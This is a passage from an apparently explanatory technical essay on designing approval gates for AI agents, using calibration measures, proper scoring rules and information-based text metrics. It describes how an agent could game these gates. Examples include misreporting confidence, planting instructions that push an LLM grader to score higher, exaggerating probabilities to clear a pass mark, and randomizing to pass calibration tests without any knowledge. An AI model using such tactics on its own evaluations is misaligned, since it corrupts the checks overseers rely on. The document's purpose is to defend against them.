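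The same reasoning leads to a simple fix for squared binned error. An evaluator can sort the reports, divide them into bins with equal numbers of cases, and use the squared sums. The agent then can't gain by changing the bin sizes. The measure is sound if the number of bins grows slowly with the number of cases.

The two-bin error is also complete and sound. If a model always reports 0.95 and only 60% of its changes are sound, its error stays near 0.35², or about 0.12, however many cases the company collects. With T cases, the measure can detect miscalibration as small as roughly 1/√T, and Hartline and colleagues prove that no measure can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

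The guarantee fails if outcomes are linked. Suppose two code changes depend on the same library, so they are equally likely to both work or both fail. An honest agent reports 0.5 for each and has an expected two-bin error of 0.25. It can lower the expected error to 0.20 by reporting 0.25 for one and 0.75 for the other, because half of the boundaries then put the two changes in separate bins. A proper score applied to each report separately doesn't reward this misreporting.

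### Measures for more than two outcomes

Many gates concern questions with several possible answers. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the squared binned error to these questions. One version, *classwise* calibration, applies this error separately to the probability of each possible answer and averages the results. This version is truthful for the same reason as before.

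Evaluators more often check only the agent's confidence in its top answer, which lets the agent lower its expected error by naming a less likely answer. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, and the agent gives one of them a 0.5 chance, another 0.1, and the rest 0.05 each. If it names the most likely answer with a confidence of 0.5, its expected squared error is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it instead reports nearly equal probabilities, with the 0.1 answer slightly ahead, its expected squared error falls to about 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The language models that Damani and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone exploited a similar loophole by giving useless answers with zero confidence.

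Lu and colleagues close this loophole by adding the share of wrong answers, divided by the number of cases. Before that division, an honest answer with probability p of being correct now contributes p(1 − p) + (1 − p) = 1 − p². The agent therefore does best by naming the most likely answer and stating its true probability. The added term shrinks as the number of cases grows, so the measure still approaches zero for a calibrated agent.

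They tested these measures on neural networks that classify small images into 100 categories. They saved many versions of each network during training and used separate images to adjust each version's probabilities. With the standard confidence measures, more accurate networks could look better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins, whereas with the truthful measures they had lower errors whatever the number of bins.

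The ranking guarantee depends on the networks being close to calibrated, which they all were after the adjustment. Lu and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not hold for language models after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, because their stated confidence can be far from their accuracy.

### Reporting one case at a time

A company that monitors a model over several weeks usually learns whether one change worked before the model reports on the next. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, August 2026) proves that no calibration measure can be complete, sound and exactly truthful in this setting, even if the outcomes are independent.

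The idea is simplest for a measure that ignores the order of the cases. Suppose the first n cases are fair coin tosses and the next n are certain to be 1. An honest agent reports 0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second. With probability 1/2ⁿ, all the tosses come out 0. The agent's record then has n reports of 0.5 whose outcomes were all 0 and n reports of 1 whose outcomes were all 1, so the agent looks badly miscalibrated.

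If the agent keeps reporting 0.5 through the second half, exactly half of its 0.5 reports are followed by a 1, so its record looks perfectly calibrated. For long enough records, any complete and sound measure must give this record a lower error than the honest one. An agent that is honest except after this rare run of bad luck therefore has a lower expected error than one that is always honest.

Some measures depend on the order of the cases, so the full proof turns a calibrated record into a miscalibrated one by changing one case at a time. The miscalibrated record has the higher error, so at least one of these changes must raise it. Gokul and colleagues then construct a forecasting problem in which the honest report at that step has the higher error.

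The gain from such dishonesty can be tiny. With 20 coin tosses, the chance that all come out 0 is about one in a million. Gokul and colleagues also construct complete and sound measures for which the advantage of any dishonest strategy shrinks almost exponentially with the number of cases. They start from the smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for chance, and set negative results to zero. An honest agent then almost always gets zero, which leaves little for a strategic agent to improve. They add a small squared-error term, which favors honest reports, and reduce its weight as the number of cases grows.

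A company could therefore make the incentive negligible in long records. It could also collect all the reports before revealing any outcomes and, if the outcomes are independent, use the two-bin error. Collecting the reports first protects AUC as well.

### The weak reward for information

Even an exactly truthful calibration measure gives an agent little reason to learn about the cases. Hartline and colleagues show that a calibrated agent's expected two-bin error is its expected Brier score divided by the number of cases. Suppose each code change has either a 0.7 or a 0.3 chance of being sound, and both kinds are equally likely. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart and reports the true chances has an expected Brier score of 0.21, and an agent that always reports 0.5 has 0.25. With 100 changes, their expected two-bin errors are 0.0021 and 0.0025. If the agent knows that the sample contains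 exactly 50 changes of each kind, always reporting 0.5 has the same expected error as reporting the true chances.

Collecting more cases doesn't make the difference in calibration error easier to detect. The second agent's calibration error varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.35/T, nearly nine times the gap between the agents, and both shrink at the same rate. The gap in Brier scores stays at 0.04 as cases accumulate, while the noise in the comparison falls. With 1,000 cases, the Brier gap is about seven times its standard error.

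The weak reward follows from completeness. A complete measure must approach zero for every calibrated agent, including one that knows only the base rate, so any gap between that agent's score and an expert's must shrink toward zero. An agent can pass some calibration tests without knowing even the base rate. A company can use a truthful calibration measure to check whether changes rated 0.9 are sound about 90% of the time, but it needs a proper score to find out whether the model can tell sound changes from faulty ones.

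## Extending the idea to written answers

Most of what language models produce is text with no probability attached. In the running example, the model might write a review of each code change, and the company might use the quality of these reviews to decide whether the model can replace a human reviewer. A proper scoring rule can't grade a review directly, because such a rule scores a probability against an outcome.

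In this section, higher scores are better. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) set a different requirement for text. Rewriting an answer without adding information about the task should not raise its expected score. For example, a longer, smoother or more confident version of a review should score no higher than the original, and a version with half the content missing should score lower.

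### Asking a language model for a grade

Evaluators often ask a second language model to grade written answers. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) shows how easily an agent can manipulate such a grade. Wu and Hartline had GPT-4 compare students' reviews of each other's homework with the instructor's review. Adding a passage that told the grader to score slightly higher raised the average grade by 0.10 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the prompt warned GPT-4 about manipulation.

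Graders also respond to features that have little to do with quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports that they confuse presentation with substance. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that stronger graders were less biased toward longer answers and answers in a particular position, but still biased. Combining repeated grades helped little when the errors were correlated.

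Changing the grader can also change the grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that some models graded essays much more harshly than others. Providers also changed models without notice, and one model became unavailable during the study. A gate with a fixed passing grade could therefore become easier or harder to pass even if the agent stayed the same.

### Scoring the claims in a text

If the company has a trusted review of each change, it can use a proper scoring rule after all. Wu and Hartline's method has four steps:

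1. A language model lists the points that trusted reviews of similar work raise, such as whether a change has a security flaw.
2. It marks whether each trusted review agrees or disagrees with each point, which gives a base rate for the point.
3. It marks whether the agent's review agrees, disagrees or says nothing about each point.
4. A proper scoring rule compares the agent's marks with those of the trusted review of the same work. Saying nothing counts as reporting the base rate.

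Suppose 20% of changes have a security flaw. One suitable rule, called V-shaped, gives these scores:

| The agent's review | Trusted review finds a flaw | Trusted review finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a flaw | 1 | 0.375 |
| Rules out a flaw | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that hasn't read the change has an expected score of 0.5 whatever it writes. Reporting a flaw, for example, gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. An agent that knows the answer has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7.

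An uninformed agent can't gain by planting instructions in its review either. The instructions may change the marks, but the agent must choose them without knowing what the trusted review says, and no fixed set of marks scores better on average than the base rate. For informed agents, the guarantee requires the language model to read each point correctly more often than not. It also assumes that an agent either knows the answer on a point or knows only the base rate, so it doesn't cover an agent that thinks a point is probably fine but isn't sure.

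Wu and Hartline tested several versions in three university classes. The most consistent one had rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.65 with the instructor's grades for the reviews, compared with 0.84, 0.73 and 0.43 for direct grading by GPT-4. It tracked students' overall course grades better than direct grading in all three classes, but each class had only 12 to 24 students, so these comparisons are rough.

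In *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) improved agreement with instructors by choosing the proper rule whose scores were closest to the instructor's grades. For individual reviews, the chosen rule's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the grades, compared with 0.29 for a rule that weighted all points equally.

### Information shared with another answer

Often the company has no trusted review, only a second reviewer who may also be wrong. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed rewarding people for how well their reports predict a peer's report. *Mutual information*, which measures how much one text helps to predict another, can extend this idea to text.

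Suppose every faulty change has its bug in either the login code or the payment code, with equal probability. The agent always names the right place, and the second reviewer, whose text serves as the *reference*, names it 80% of the time. Their reviews agree 80% of the time if they concern the same change and 50% of the time if they concern two unrelated changes. One measure of shared information, based on *total variation*, is the difference between these rates, 0.3. Shannon's measure instead averages the logarithm of how much the agent's review raises or lowers the probability of what the reference says:

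0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits.

Suppose the agent rewrites its review without consulting the code or the reference again. If it names the wrong place in one review out of ten, agreement on the same change falls to 74% and the first measure falls to 0.24. If it writes the same review for every change, both measures fall to zero. If it only polishes the prose, both stay the same. No such rewriting can increase the information the review shares with the reference, a result known as the *data-processing inequality*.

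The proof is short for total variation. Let d(x, y) be the probability that the agent writes x and the reference is y, minus the probability of that pair if the two texts were unrelated. The shared information is half the sum of |d(x, y)| over all pairs. If rewriting turns x into x′ with probability K(x′|x), the new differences are

d′(x′, y) = Σₓ K(x′|x) d(x, y).

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, and the probabilities K(x′|x) add up to 1 over all x′, so the sum of |d′| can't exceed the sum of |d|. Rewriting can reduce the total by making positive and negative differences cancel.

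A score that equals the shared information has the same guarantee, which is weaker than strict propriety because rewriting a review may leave the score unchanged. An agent that always swapped the words "login" and "payment" would keep the full 0.28 bits, since anyone who knew about the swap could undo it. A practical metric has to penalize such reviews by scoring words according to their ordinary meanings.

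The guarantee rests on two assumptions. First, the agent's text and the reference must be independent given the task, meaning they share only what each drew from the task. This fails if the agent has seen the reference. Second, the estimate of the shared information must be accurate, since nobody can compute the exact value over all possible texts. If the expected score is always within ε of the true value, rewriting can raise it by at most 2ε, because the score could be ε too low for the original and ε too high for the new version. The ε bound has to hold for every rewriting an agent might try, including strange texts that the estimator handles badly.

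### GEM, GPPM and TVD-MI

Xu and colleagues show that three earlier metrics differ in which measure of information they use, how they estimate it, how they divide the text, and how they obtain predictions from a language model.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduces GEM, which uses Shannon's measure. A language model assigns a probability to the reference, token by token, first without the agent's text and then with it. The score is the increase in log probability, which is how much the agent's text improves the log score of the model's prediction.

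*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents GPPM, which also rewards a review for helping to predict another review. One version, GPPM-J, breaks the other review into separate statements and asks a language model how strongly the review being scored supports each one.

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) presents TVD-MI, a score based on total variation. A language model reads two whole texts and judges whether they come from the same source. The score is the rate of "yes" answers for pairs of texts about the same task, minus the rate for pairs about different tasks.

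Xu and colleagues also used the framework to develop a new metric, which combines total variation with separate statements. If a review supports six of the ten statements in its own reference and one of the ten in a reference for another task, it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Generic praise scores low because it tends to support both references.

### Testing the metrics against manipulation

Xu and colleagues compared these metrics with direct grading on seven data sets. Three contained peer reviews, two contained summaries and two contained answers to questions. They ran three kinds of test:

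- **Agreement with people.** They measured the rank correlation between scores and human ratings on the four data sets with numerical ratings.
- **Sensitivity to degradation.** They made texts worse, for example by deleting every other sentence, reversing the verdict or substituting a text about another task. A metric passed if its average score fell significantly.
- **Resistance to manipulation.** They rephrased texts, added empty filler, or made the claims more positive, negative, hedged or extreme. A metric passed if its average score did not rise significantly.

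| Metric | Correlation, student reviews (two sets) | Correlation, summaries | Correlation, medical answers | Degradation tests failed, of 37 | Manipulation tests failed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as grader | 0.54, 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as grader | 0.51, 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as grader | 0.46, 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 5 | 20 |
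| GPT-4o-mini as grader | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.46, 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29, 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 15 | 0 |
| New statement-level metric | 0.20, 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |

GPPM-J had correlations between 0.04 and 0.31, and Xu and colleagues didn't include it in the other two kinds of test.

An evaluator who looked only at agreement with people would choose direct grading, which is also the easiest to manipulate. On one set of long answers, all four graders gave scores 0.30 to 0.79 standard deviations higher when a rewrite hedged every claim, and 0.18 to 0.62 higher when it exaggerated every claim. Since opposite changes both raised scores, the graders may have been rewarding the rewriter's style. The statement-level metric changed by 0.00 with hedging and −0.01 with exaggeration.

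Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests when it graded texts directly and none when it answered the narrower questions that TVD-MI and the statement-level metric use. Because the same model did both, the difference can't be due to a better language model.

TVD-MI passed every manipulation test, but a metric that barely responds to changes in a text would pass those tests easily. TVD-MI missed 15 of the 37 degradations. On two of the three peer review sets, it did not significantly penalize reviews with reversed verdicts, which is understandable because a reversed review is still recognizably about the same paper. The statement-level metric caught every reversal, so its resistance to manipulation is more convincing.

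The statement-level metric failed in three cases, all involving replacement texts that a model wrote from limited context, such as the opening of a news story. The direct graders often preferred these replacements. On medical answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored them 1.18 standard deviations higher than the originals, and GPT-5-mini scored them 1.01 higher. This test is less clear-cut than the others because a capable model can sometimes answer a medical question well without further context.

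### Errors in the estimate

The data-processing inequality applies to the true shared information, so an agent can still exploit errors in the estimate. When Xu and colleagues compressed medical answers to a small fraction of their length, TVD-MI's average score rose by 0.34 standard deviations, although compression can't add information. GEM failed five of the six manipulation tests on reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, but the score increases were small. Rephrasing raised GEM's score by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave as a grader.

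Robertson and Koyejo found similar errors with four surface changes, such as altering capital letters or adding padding. All four raised TVD-MI's scores by 0.03 to 0.11. TVD-MI still separated faithful from problematic summaries better than direct grading did. Its AUCs were 0.71 to 0.76, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for a grader that saw the source text.

These experiments used fixed lists of changes. A model trained against a metric could discover others, so Xu and colleagues recommend tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score. A company that relies on such a metric should also keep the underlying language model fixed, since replacing it could change the scores, as replacing a direct grader does.

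### Shared information and correctness

Even a perfect estimate would measure what two texts have in common, which may include a mistake. If the agent and the reference reviewer misunderstand a library in the same way, their agreement counts as information. Xu and colleagues warn in the GEM paper that if every reference comes from one model, that model may unfairly get the highest score.

Robertson and Koyejo's results show how much shared information can differ from quality. In their test on news articles, TVD-MI gave an average of 0.62 to summaries containing invented conspiracy theories and 0.64 to summaries written by people. Direct grading did much worse, giving the conspiracy summaries 0.70 and the human ones 0.23. On reviews of research papers, TVD-MI scored low-effort AI reviews higher (0.89) than real human reviews (0.82).

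Shared information can also be true but useless. Two reviews of a paper help predict each other if both repeat its abstract. GEM and GPPM therefore have versions that subtract what the abstract already predicts. In the GEM experiments, several large language models outscored human reviewers even after this correction. The human reviewers scored highest only when the metric also discounted strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated.

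An agent could exploit this by listing every file and function that a code change touches. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the agent is adding real information about the task. Robertson and Koyejo did not test this strategy but suggest preventing it may require task-specific limits or separate quality checks.

Scoring against a reference also means that a model may get no credit for finding a real bug that the reference reviewer missed. The company could also ask the model for the probability that each change is faulty and apply a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. The model would then get credit for being right when the reference reviewer was wrong.

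## What a pass mark does to a proper score

The company can compute a proper score from a stated probability and a known outcome, and lower scores are again better. But to decide whether the model may merge its own changes, it also needs a *pass mark*, the level at which the gate switches from reject to accept. An agent that optimizes for passing no longer minimizes its expected score, so a proper score no longer guarantees honesty. How the agent distorts its reports depends on whether the pass mark applies to the score or to the reported probability.

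### A pass mark on the score

Suppose the company judges a model on one code change and passes it if its Brier score is at most 0.1. The model estimates that the change has a 0.6 chance of working. If it reports 0.6, its score will be 0.16 or 0.36, so it can't pass. If it reports 0.9, its score will be 0.01 if the change works and 0.81 if it fails, so it has a 60% chance of passing by its own estimate. Exaggerating worsens its expected score from 0.24 to 0.33, but passing depends only on whether the actual score is at most 0.1.

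A strict pass mark rewards variance because a near miss and a terrible score have the same consequence. An agent that would fail with an honest report loses nothing by making its bad result worse, and it gains if its good result becomes good enough to pass. Under the Brier score, the two possible results for a report r above 0.5 differ by 2r − 1, so a more extreme report increases the variance.

A lenient pass mark rewards caution instead. If the mark were 0.3, an honest report of 0.6 would pass 60% of the time. A report of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so it would always pass.

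### Averaging over many changes

Averaging over many independent cases weakens these incentives. Suppose the model reports on 100 changes, each with a 0.6 chance of working, and passes if its average Brier score is at most 0.22. If it honestly reports 0.6 every time, its expected average is 0.24, and it passes only if at least 70 changes work, which happens 2.5% of the time. If it reports 0.67 instead, it passes if at least 68 work, and its chance of passing rises to about 6%.

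If the model has to give every change the same probability, it does best by reporting 0.67, as if it had the success rate it needs to pass. An agent that believed 0.67 would have an expected score of 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.22, and so would just meet the mark.

With 1,000 changes, the chance of passing is below 1 in 100,000 for either report. A model that comfortably meets the mark also gains little from distortion, because it will almost certainly pass anyway. The advantage of distortion shrinks as cases accumulate but doesn't reach zero.

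The incentive to gamble shrinks less if the model learns each outcome before making its next report. The model can then report honestly until the end and gamble only if it is narrowly behind. If the average score over 100 changes must be at most 0.22, the total can be at most 22. A model with a total of 21.9 after 99 changes needs a score of at most 0.1 on the last one, so it faces the same problem as a model judged on a single change.

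The company could remove the distortion by replacing the pass mark with a lottery like Hossain and Okui's, in which the chance of approval falls linearly as the score rises. But such a lottery does a poor job of separating good models from bad ones. If the chance of approval were 1 minus the average Brier score, a model averaging 0.15 would pass 85% of the time, and one that always predicted 0.5 would pass 75%.

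### Contests with one winner

In a winner-take-all contest, each entrant's pass mark is the highest score among its rivals. A company that tests several models and adopts the one with the best score is running such a contest.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters. The first believes an event has a 0.8 chance of happening, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first believes has a 20% chance. By reporting slightly more than 0.9 instead, the first would win whenever the event happens, raising their estimated chance of winning to 80%.

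Real contestants do this. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, runs an annual competition to predict the results of a U.S. college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, said he modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The organizers of such a contest don't get the entrants' true probabilities, and the entrants spend effort predicting each other.

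Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give a strict incentive for honesty if a fixed rule picks the winner from the reports and outcomes. With a single event and the rivals' reports held fixed, any report wins always, never, only if the event happens, or only if it doesn't. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities but there are only these four cases, so many of the probabilities must win in exactly the same circumstances. A forecaster who believes one of them does just as well by reporting another. More events add more cases, but the number stays finite. The argument doesn't need a rival, so it also applies to a pass mark for a single agent.

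Their solution is a lottery called ELF. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (average Brier score of the others − own Brier score)/n.

These chances add up to 1, and none can be negative because Brier scores lie between 0 and 1. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so their best strategy is to minimize their own expected score by reporting honestly. In the two-forecaster example, the one who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and a 49.4% chance with a report of 0.95.

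A lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning equals their share of the total points would not always reward honesty, because the total depends on the outcome. Suppose each forecaster earns 1 minus their Brier score, and one who believes an event has a probability of 0.5 faces a rival who always reports 1. By the first forecaster's own estimate, reporting 0.8 would give a 74% chance of winning, compared with 71% for honestly reporting 0.5.

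ELF often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster. Nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 forecasters wins at most 2% of the time. A variant for several events, called I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. It keeps the incentive for honesty if forecasters believe they could learn nothing about one event from information about another. For independent events, its chance of choosing the best forecaster approaches 1 as the number of events grows.

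If one of two forecasters has an expected Brier score 0.02 better than the other's on every event, that forecaster wins each lottery with a probability of 51%. The better forecaster would need about 10,000 events to have a 98% chance of winning the contest.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) shows that accepting approximate honesty can make selection efficient. From n forecasters, standard online learning algorithms can choose one whose accuracy is within ε of the best after a number of events proportional to log(n)/ε², the same rate as when all the forecasters are honest.

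### A pass mark on the report

Many gates apply the pass mark to the stated probability. The company might merge every change that the model rates at 0.8 or higher and compute the Brier score later. The model is then rewarded both for a high report, which gets the change merged, and for an accurate one, which gets a better score.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, models this problem with a mayor who must either hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. She asks a weather forecaster for the probability of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gains if she rents the hall. Even if the mayor pays him according to a proper score, he has a reason to overstate the chance of rain.

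The mayor can fix this by subtracting the forecaster's private gain from his payment. If he gains $50 when she rents the hall, she pays him $50 less whenever she rents it. He then has no stake in her decision, and the proper score gives him a reason to be honest. Boutilier proves that any payment rule under which honesty is optimal consists of a proper score minus the forecaster's stake in the decision. Keeping the decision rule secret would reduce the incentive to misreport but not remove it, because the forecaster could still guess roughly where the mayor's cutoff lies.

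The mayor has to know how much each decision is worth to the forecaster. If she knows each value only to within a range of width δ, he may be able to gain up to 2δ by misreporting. With the Brier score, exaggerating by x worsens his expected score by x², so if δ is 0.005, the most he can gain is 0.01, and he has no reason to exaggerate by more than 0.1. He has the most to gain when his belief is near the mayor's cutoff, where a wrong decision does her little harm.

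No deduction is necessary if the expert and the decision-maker have the same interests. Suppose merging a sound change saves the company one hour of review and merging a faulty one leads to four hours of repairs. Merging is then worthwhile if the chance that the change is sound is above 0.8, where the expected saving is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 hours. If the model earns 1 point for a sound merged change and loses 4 for a faulty one, it also benefits on average from approval only above 0.8, so it gains nothing by misleading the company. The conflict arises when the model benefits from approval whether or not the change works.

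### Why a good approval rule conflicts with honesty

The company may be unable to subtract anything from the model's reward. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) point out in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* that an AI agent has no budget to charge and that its training may already have fixed its rewards. They therefore take the score as given and look for the best approval rule.

Let v be the value of approval to the agent, measured in the same units as the score. Leaving out the part of the Brier score that the agent can't influence, an agent that believes p and reports r expects

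v × (chance of approval at r) − (p − r)².

The penalty for exaggerating grows with the square of the exaggeration. Where a higher report raises the chance of approval, the benefit grows in proportion to the exaggeration, so the benefit exceeds the penalty when the exaggeration is small enough.

The only rule that keeps every agent honest gives all reports the same chance of approval, so it can't separate good changes from bad ones. A rule that raises the chance of approval in a straight line as the report rises does less damage than most, because it shifts reports by a constant amount. If the chance of approval equals the report and v is 0.01, every agent adds 0.005 to its report, unless that would take it above 1. The company could subtract 0.005 to recover the honest report. But a straight-line rule can't reject every change below 0.8 and approve every change above it. Lovén and Tarkoma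 prove that the best approval rule is never a straight line when v is small enough to make perfect sorting possible, so a company that chooses the rule with the best decisions also gives agents an incentive to misreport.

### The reserve report

Suppose approval is worth 0.01 to the model and the company sets the bar at its break-even probability of 0.8. A model that estimates the probability at 0.75 can report 0.8 instead, which lowers its expected score by 0.05², or 0.0025. Exaggerating benefits the model whenever its estimate is between 0.7 and 0.8, so the company would merge changes that it should reject. But the company can predict this exaggeration and allow for it, so it can still make the right decisions.

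The bar belongs at 0.9. A model that believes 0.8 would have to exaggerate by 0.1, which costs 0.01, exactly what approval is worth:

| Belief | Cost of reporting 0.9 | Best report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.75 | Rejected |
| 0.79 | 0.0121 | 0.79 | Rejected |
| 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.80 or 0.90 | Either |
| 0.85 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | Approved |
| 0.95 | – | 0.95 | Approved |

Models with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 inflate their reports to 0.9, but inflating isn't worthwhile for models with beliefs below 0.8. The company approves exactly the changes it would have approved if it could read the models' beliefs.

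Lovén and Tarkoma call this bar the *reserve*. For any strictly proper score, it is the report at which the expected score an agent at the break-even probability loses by misreporting equals v, the value of approval. Under the Brier score, the reserve is the break-even probability plus √v. Under the log score, with approval worth 0.01 in that score's units, it would be about 0.852. The company doesn't need to know how common each belief is, because the reserve depends only on whether an agent at the break-even probability gains by misreporting.

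The decisions are right, but the reports are no longer accurate probabilities. If beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 are equally common, changes rated exactly 0.9 will work only about 85% of the time. This does no harm if the company uses the number only to decide approval, but it matters if someone else relies on it, such as a clinician reading a triage score or an insurer setting a premium.

To get honest reports as well, the company would need Boutilier's deduction. It could set the bar at 0.8 and deduct 0.01 from the model's score for each approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any mechanism that makes honesty optimal in this setting must include such a deduction. The reports become honest, but the approval decisions are the same as with the bar at 0.9.

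### How steeply approval must rise

With a sharp cutoff at 0.9, a tiny difference in the report can decide the outcome. The company could instead approve some reports below 0.9 at random, with a chance that rises toward the bar. To keep the sorting perfect, the chance of approval at a report r between 0.8 and 0.9 can't exceed

(r − 0.8)²/0.01.

This limit is 25% at a report of 0.85 and 64% at 0.88. If the company exceeded it at any report, some models with beliefs slightly below 0.8 would gain by sending that report. The chance must also be zero for reports below 0.8 and reach 100% at 0.9. Models with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 still do best by reporting 0.9.

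These limits prevent the rule from rising too gently. The gentlest straight line that works rises from 0% at 0.85 to 100% at 0.9, so the chance of approval increases by 20 percentage points for every 0.01 increase in the report. Lovén and Tarkoma call this rate the *critical slope* and prove that every continuous rule that sorts perfectly must be at least this steep somewhere. Under the Brier score, the critical slope is 2/√v, so a less valuable approval requires a steeper rule.

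If the chance of approval rises in a straight line from zero at a report of 0.8 to 100% at 0.9, the line is only half as steep as necessary. A model whose belief is 0.79 would report 0.84 and get approval 40% of the time, although the company would rather reject it. A model whose belief is 0.83 would report 0.88 and get approval only 80% of the time. Slight shortfalls in steepness matter much less, because just below the critical slope, the company's loss under the best available rule is roughly proportional to the cube of the shortfall. Halving the shortfall therefore cuts the loss to about an eighth.

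### If approval is worth more than the company thinks

How well the reserve works depends on how accurately the company estimates v, the value of approval. With the bar at 0.9, the lowest belief that gains approval is 0.9 − √v. If v is actually 0.0225, models with beliefs as low as 0.75 will gain approval. If v is only 0.0025, the gate will reject good changes from models with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.85. Because v can differ between models, they may need different bars.

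The model's reports could help the company check its estimate of v. If v is the same for every change, no reports should fall between the lowest belief that gains approval and the bar. A gap from 0.77 to 0.9 would imply that v is 0.13², or about 0.017. The company would need enough reports to tell a real gap from chance, and differences in v between changes would blur the gap's lower edge.

The penalty for exaggeration must also be large enough to offset the benefit of approval. Under the Brier score, a model whose actual estimate is 0.8 can raise its report all the way to 1 and lose only 0.04 in expected score. If approval is worth more than that, some models whose actual estimates are below 0.8 will pass even if the pass mark is 1.

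An ordinary training reward could easily exceed this limit. Suppose a developer gives a model 1 point for every approved change and subtracts its Brier score, so that approval is worth v = 1. Even a model that assigns a change a 0.1 chance of working gains by reporting 1, because this raises its expected Brier score by only 0.81. The developer would have to multiply the Brier penalty by 25 to reduce v to 0.04, and by 100 to reduce it to 0.01. The developer could also reduce the value of approval itself, for example by making the reward depend on later statistical evidence.

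If the company can't change the rewards, it can approve a random fraction of the changes that the model rates at 1. When approval is worth 0.08, approving half of them reduces the expected value of approval to 0.04. Models whose belief is above 0.8 then report 1, and those below 0.8 stay honest. The company avoids bad merges but loses half of the good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule that rejects essentially every model below the break-even point does better, but they leave open whether the company could gain by letting some of those models through.

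The log score has no such limit because it is unbounded. But if the company caps reports at 0.999, a model whose honest estimate is 0.8 can lose at most about 0.88 points of expected score by exaggerating. That penalty would still be too small to deter exaggeration if approval were worth 1 point.

Boutilier's model and the one by Lovén and Tarkoma both assume that the company learns the outcome whether or not it approves the change. If nobody runs a rejected change, the company can't score the report that led to the rejection.

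## Tests that an uninformed agent can pass, and contracts that deter it

The models in the previous section had information about each code change and distorted it. A gate also has to handle uninformed agents that try to pass. Suppose a model reports on a long series of changes and receives each outcome before making its next report. The company wants a pass-or-fail test that shows whether the model has any information about the code.

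A model that reports the true probabilities will almost always pass a calibration test in the long run. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showing that an agent with no knowledge can also pass, on every possible sequence of outcomes, if it chooses its reports partly at random. This makes the test nearly useless for distinguishing informed agents from uninformed ones.

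An agent that doesn't randomize its reports can fail the test. If the outcome happens to be 1 whenever the agent reports less than 0.5 and 0 whenever it reports more, its record will be terrible. Randomizing prevents this as long as the outcome doesn't depend on the agent's random draw.

One such strategy uses only multiples of 0.1 and keeps a running error for each of them. Suppose 1s have followed the report 0.6 two more times than predicted, and have followed 0.7 two fewer times than predicted. The agent tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.6 and 0.7. If the outcome is 1, either the error for 0.6 grows by 0.4 or the error for 0.7 shrinks by 0.3. If the outcome is 0, either the error for 0.6 shrinks by 0.6 or the error for 0.7 grows by 0.7. The total error grows by 0.05 on average in both cases, so the expected change doesn't depend on the outcome.

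The agent can always find two neighboring reports like these, or one with no error, because a report of 0 can never be too high and a report of 1 can never be too low. If the two errors differ in size, the agent biases the coin toward the report with the smaller error. By using steps finer than 0.1, it can make its long-run calibration error as small as it likes.

### Why other tests fail too

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended this result far beyond calibration. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, give a version of the proof. It covers any test that ends after a fixed number of cases and uses only the outcomes and the reports that the agent actually made. Suppose an agent that knows the true probabilities passes at least 95% of the time, whatever process generates the outcomes. The argument then treats the test as a game between nature, which picks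 the process, and the agent, which wants to pass:

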